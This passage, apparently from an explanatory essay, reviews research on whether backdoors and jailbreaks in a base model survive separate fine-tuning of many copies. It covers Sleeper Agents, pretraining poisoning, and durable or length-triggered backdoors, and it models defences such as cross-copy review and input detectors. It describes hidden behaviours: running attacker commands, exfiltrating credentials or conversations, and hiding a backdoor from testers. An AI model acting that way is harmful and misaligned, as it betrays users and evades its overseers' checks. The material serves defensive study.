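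A written reminder to behave safely, included in the context each time the model ran, helped even less for most models. It lowered the success rate by 19 points for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2 to 8 points for the others. This is the nearest equivalent to giving the company's copies a general note to be careful. A specific warning about one trick might do more, but Tan and colleagues didn't test that.

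Their own defence worked much better. Before fine-tuning, they secretly rearranged and rescaled the base model's internal weights without changing any of its answers. After fine-tuning, the selected attacks worked only 16% to 34% of the time, and the models did their ordinary tasks about as well as before.

It isn't obvious why this should help. The rearranged model initially gives the same answers as the base model, so every attack on the base model must also work on it. The protection can only arise during fine-tuning, perhaps because the rescaled weights respond differently to the same training. Tan and colleagues argue that the rearrangement breaks the link between the two models' representations, but other researchers would need to repeat the experiment to confirm this.

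If the defence holds up, the company could rearrange each copy differently before training it for its job, so that the copies differ more than they would from their work alone. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained a rearranged model could work out approximately how it had been rearranged, so a thief who stole the claims copy might be able to undo its protection.

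## Backdoors that survive further training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model on purpose, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness that nobody intended. If someone plants a backdoor before the copying, all thousand copies start with the same hidden behaviour and trigger. A copy may then work for years without encountering the trigger, much as the healthy identical twin of someone with schizophrenia can carry the risk for life without falling ill.

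A backdoor should in principle survive separate experience if no training example contains the trigger, because training then does not directly penalise the hidden behaviour.

The weakness in this argument is that a model uses the same weights for the trigger as for everything else. The jailbreak experiments suggested that fine-tuning largely preserves how the base model represents text, but it still changes the weights, so the backdoor could fade as a side effect. Researchers have tested this by planting backdoors in models, training the models further on clean data, and measuring the *success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger that still produce the hidden behaviour.

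### Sleeper Agents and later tests

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. One of their models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for its better attempts), and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it not to.

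The backdoors could survive all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even help hide a backdoor by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

Later studies support the result for reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Boisvert and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged.

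The effect of model size is less certain. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of published attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. For example, other researchers had reported that a backdoor planted in one language worked almost perfectly in others, but this failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Such results partly reflect whether a backdoor takes hold at all, which is separate from how long it lasts.

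### From raw text to a finished agent

Hubinger's team planted its backdoors in models that already knew how to write. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted theirs earlier, in the raw text from which a model first learns language. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, and then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. This later training had three stages:

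- supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, which the model went through five times
- preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, three times
- reinforcement learning on 200 tasks, ten times

The hidden behaviour was running a command that let the attacker control the user's machine. The table shows results for the stronger of two designs, whose trigger can occur in ordinary requests. In the three middle columns, a request counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

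| Model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The second and third stages made little difference. We can't tell how much of the backdoor the first stage removed. Before that stage, the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, and that alone gave most of them low scores.

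The last column is the better guide to what happens when an agent encounters the trigger once. It also shows that the backdoor works repeatedly on some requests and rarely or never on others. If every attempt on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for about 98% of requests, but the actual figure was 52%.

Part of the unevenness comes from differences between training runs. Hu and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model the final rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Copies all come from a single run, so they would all start with an equally strong backdoor.

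The other design, which showed the link between trigger and command in sample conversations instead of stating it in ordinary prose, was much weaker. With the same trigger, its final rate was 3.2% at 4 billion weights and 0.3% at 1.7 billion, even with 32 attempts. The choice of trigger also mattered. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the stronger design reached only 10.5% in the largest model.

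### Backdoors that fade

In other experiments, further training on clean text removed most of the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The amount of poisoned text needed to create a backdoor hardly depended on how much clean text the model learned from alongside it. The backdoors worked almost every time directly after the poisoning, but weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. How quickly they weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

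Zhan and colleagues saw a much steeper decline in coding agents. Their backdoor made an agent send a file of secret credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They fine-tuned the agents with 3,000 updates on records of successful programming work, and followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They tested an ordinary backdoor and one that they had designed to last:

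| Model size | Ordinary, at release | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Built to last, after fine-tuning | Built to last, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a measured rate of 20% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Even so, fine-tuning clearly removed at least two thirds of the ordinary backdoor at every model size. The largest model did not keep the most of the backdoor, which fits poorly with *Sleeper Agents* and with the results of Hu and colleagues.

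This fine-tuning was heavier than the fine-tuning in the jailbreak experiments, after which many jailbreaks still worked. The same rough estimate, which assumes that updates go in random directions, implies that 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005 move a weight by about 0.0027. That is about 14% of a typical weight, compared with 2% in those experiments.

By the same estimate, the reinforcement learning changed a typical weight by only about 0.03%, because its learning rate was a hundred times lower and it had far fewer steps. The training barely altered the model, so the backdoor's survival may be weak evidence about whether backdoors survive reinforcement learning in general.

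Zhan and colleagues also continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model that had the ordinary backdoor. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the success rate only from 20% to 17%. They then trained a version saved near the end of that run on new records, and the rate fell to 2%. In a version that continued with the old records, the rate stayed at 16%.

The comparison can't show that the novelty of the records caused this, because the new records also came from tasks that the agent had failed to solve, and training on them ran for longer (3,100 updates against 800). If novelty was the cause, varied work would remove a backdoor more thoroughly than repetitive work. A copy that handles a new kind of claim every week might then lose a backdoor that persists in a copy that schedules the same trains every day.

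The choice of training data can greatly affect how well a backdoor survives. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, the ordinary backdoor kept a success rate of 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 8% and 20% in the later version.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared four designs in smaller models. The hidden behaviour was a harmless refusal to answer. They first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the task they had used for planting, which was to label film reviews as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming, with some film reviews mixed in. Each cell gives the success rate at release, after the first round and after the second:

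| Design | 0.5 billion weights | 1 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 100%, 70%, under 30% | 87%, 4%, 2% | 46%, 0%, 0% |
| Trigger chosen for strength | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 77%, 29% | 100%, 4%, 17% |
| Direct change to the weights | 69%, 48%, 51% | 49%, 53%, 55% | 53%, 54%, 52% |
| Built to last | 100%, 99–100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

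The first two designs mostly faded, even though the second had a perfect success rate at release. The third worked on only about half of the inputs but barely declined, although Cui and colleagues did not select it for durability. So an ordinary backdoor usually fades under enough clean training, but a company can't count on that happening.

### How clean training reaches a trigger it never sees

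The simple argument fails for most of these ordinary backdoors because training on one thing can affect another. One small step of training shows how.

Let B(θ) be the backdoor's loss, a number that is low when a model with weights θ reliably produces the hidden behaviour on the trigger. Let g_B be the direction in which a change to the weights would raise B fastest, and let g_W be the same for the model's errors on its ordinary work. A training step of size η reduces the errors at work by moving the weights from θ to θ − ηg_W. The backdoor's loss then becomes approximately

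B(θ − ηg_W) ≈ B(θ) − η(g_B · g_W)

If the product g_B · g_W is zero, the work and the backdoor depend on the weights in unrelated ways, and the backdoor doesn't change. This is the assumption behind the simple argument. If the product is negative, each training step on ordinary work raises B and weakens the backdoor, even though the trigger never appears. If it is positive, ordinary work strengthens the backdoor.

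Zhan and colleagues measured this product divided by the length of g_B. For the ordinary backdoor, it was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. That backdoor survived best in the 7-billion model, where the value was closest to zero. For the backdoor built to last, the values were slightly positive, at 0.001, 0.016 and 0.024.

The backdoor's starting strength also matters. Among versions whose product was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. The two factors do not fully explain how much of a backdoor survives, because the formula describes a single small training step, and g_B and g_W change as training continues. By the formula alone, the backdoor built to last should not have faded at all, but only 21% of it was left in the 3-billion-parameter model.

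### Backdoors built to last

An attacker who expects further training can design a backdoor to survive it, and both research teams found that this makes a large difference. After fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' durable backdoor worked 2.5 to 5 times as often as the ordinary one. The backdoor that Cui and colleagues designed lost almost none of its effectiveness.

The near-perfect result probably overstates how durable such a backdoor would be in practice. Cui and colleagues designed the backdoor so that training on film reviews would tend to reinforce it, then tried to remove it by training the model on film reviews. They describe this as a hard test for the attacker, but their design may have made it easy to pass. Zhan and colleagues kept the attacker's data separate from the data for later training, and the backdoor they designed to last faded more.

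Cui and colleagues also tested two methods that developers use to stop a model from forgetting old skills. *Replay* mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training, and *freezing* holds some of the weights fixed. For the 1.5-billion model, the results after training on mathematics and programming were:

| Method | Backdoor success | Accuracy on film reviews | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
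| Neither | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Freezing | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Both methods preserved the backdoor along with the old skill. The result comes from one model and one design, and Cui and colleagues had tied the backdoor to the skill that the methods protected. But it suggests a difficulty for the company, which will want the claims copy to keep its original general competence. Training that preserves this competence may also preserve any backdoor planted in it.

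### Triggers that turn up at work

Some triggers are common enough that a copy will encounter them in its ordinary work, contrary to the assumption in the argument so far.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues used the length of the input as the backdoor's trigger, so no particular word or symbol is needed. In one version, the model reveals its confidential instructions once the input passes a certain length. When the researchers fine-tuned this model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal that the backdoor was there.

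In another version, a long enough conversation made the model try to email the conversation to an attacker, even though the user did nothing unusual. This happened in 1% of trials with conversations under 500 tokens, 37% with 500 to 700 tokens, and 75% with more than 700.

With such a trigger, copies can have the same backdoor and still fail at very different rates. The copy that answers patients' questions has long conversations and might set off the backdoor every day, while the railway copy exchanges short messages and never does. An attacker could still set it off in the railway copy by sending a long message, even though a company that compared the two copies' records would conclude that they had diverged.

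The trigger that worked best for Hu and colleagues, any file path containing a particular company's name, has a similar effect. Such a path could come up naturally on that company's machines and hardly anywhere else. The trigger worked just as well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

When a backdoor's trigger comes up during a copy's work, further training can affect the backdoor directly. Training the copy on long conversations that went well works against the backdoor. But if the company trains the copy on unchecked records of its own conversations, it may reinforce the hidden behaviour, because some of those records will contain it.

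### One trigger and a thousand copies

Suppose a company separately fine-tunes a thousand copies of a model that has a backdoor, and each copy has a 0.4 probability of keeping it. An attacker who sends the trigger to all of them should get a response from about 400. If the copies keep or lose the backdoor independently, the standard deviation is about 15, and the chance that none responds is 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²²².

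Even fine-tuning that removes the backdoor from 98% of the copies is nearly useless against an attacker who needs just one copy to hand over the files. About 20 of the 1,000 copies will still respond to the trigger, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 600 million. The fine-tuning still limits the damage to the company, because a trigger that reaches every copy at once will cause about 20 failures instead of 1,000.

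The success rates in the experiments are not quite the probability in this example. When Wen and colleagues report about 40%, they mean that one fine-tuned model responded to about 40% of the inputs with the trigger. They do not mean that 40% of models kept the backdoor. With a single attempt on each copy, the expected number of responses is 400 either way. With ten attempts, the two cases are very different:

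| What 40% means | Copies that respond to one attempt | Copies that respond within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 copies always respond, 600 never do | 400 | 400 |
| Every copy responds to 40% of attempts, independently | 400 | 994 |

If the company fine-tunes all its copies in much the same way, the second row is probably more accurate, and 400 is too low for an attacker who can try again. But Hu and colleagues' results suggest that when a request fails once, repeating it often fails too, so the attacker would have to vary the request.

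Whether one copy loses the backdoor may also be correlated with whether the others do. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, dividing the data differently changed the survival rate in the 3-billion-parameter model from 8% to 49%. If the company's offices use similar training data, most of the copies may keep the backdoor together or lose it together. The average could still be 400, but the actual number might be close to 0 or 1,000.

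However often backdoors survive further training, copies share them almost entirely because of their common origin. A strong jailbreak often works on unrelated models too, but a backdoor's trigger has practically no chance of working on a mind of another origin. When Hu and colleagues gave their triggers to models they had trained without the poisoned data, none of these models ever produced the attacker's command.

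This affects how far copies can check one another. Suppose five copies must review every request for medical files, each responds to the trigger with an independent probability of 0.4, and the majority decides. An attacker whose request contains the trigger gets the files about 32% of the time, compared with 40% from a single copy. If all five must agree, he succeeds about 1% of the time. But if each copy responds with a probability of 0.74, as in the 7-billion model with the durable backdoor, he succeeds about 22% of the time when all five must agree and about 89% of the time under a majority vote, so a majority vote is worse than relying on one copy. A sixth reviewer of a different origin, with a veto, would stop the attack in every case, provided that it would refuse the same request without the trigger.

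The company could also look for the backdoor directly, but ordinary performance tests may not reveal it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues produced the right type of command in 67.2% of tests, slightly more than the 64.6% for a clean model. However, planting a backdoor can noticeably reduce performance. In the 30-billion-parameter model used by Zhan and colleagues, it reduced the number of programming tasks solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, a drop that a company would notice if it had the original model for comparison.

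Another option is to monitor the inputs. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It caught 99% of the inputs that contained their trigger, but also flagged 10% of harmless inputs. If each of the thousand copies handled 200 requests a day, there would be about 20,000 false alarms daily. But if the company confirmed even one real trigger, it could send that trigger to every copy, several times and in different requests, and retrain or replace those that responded.
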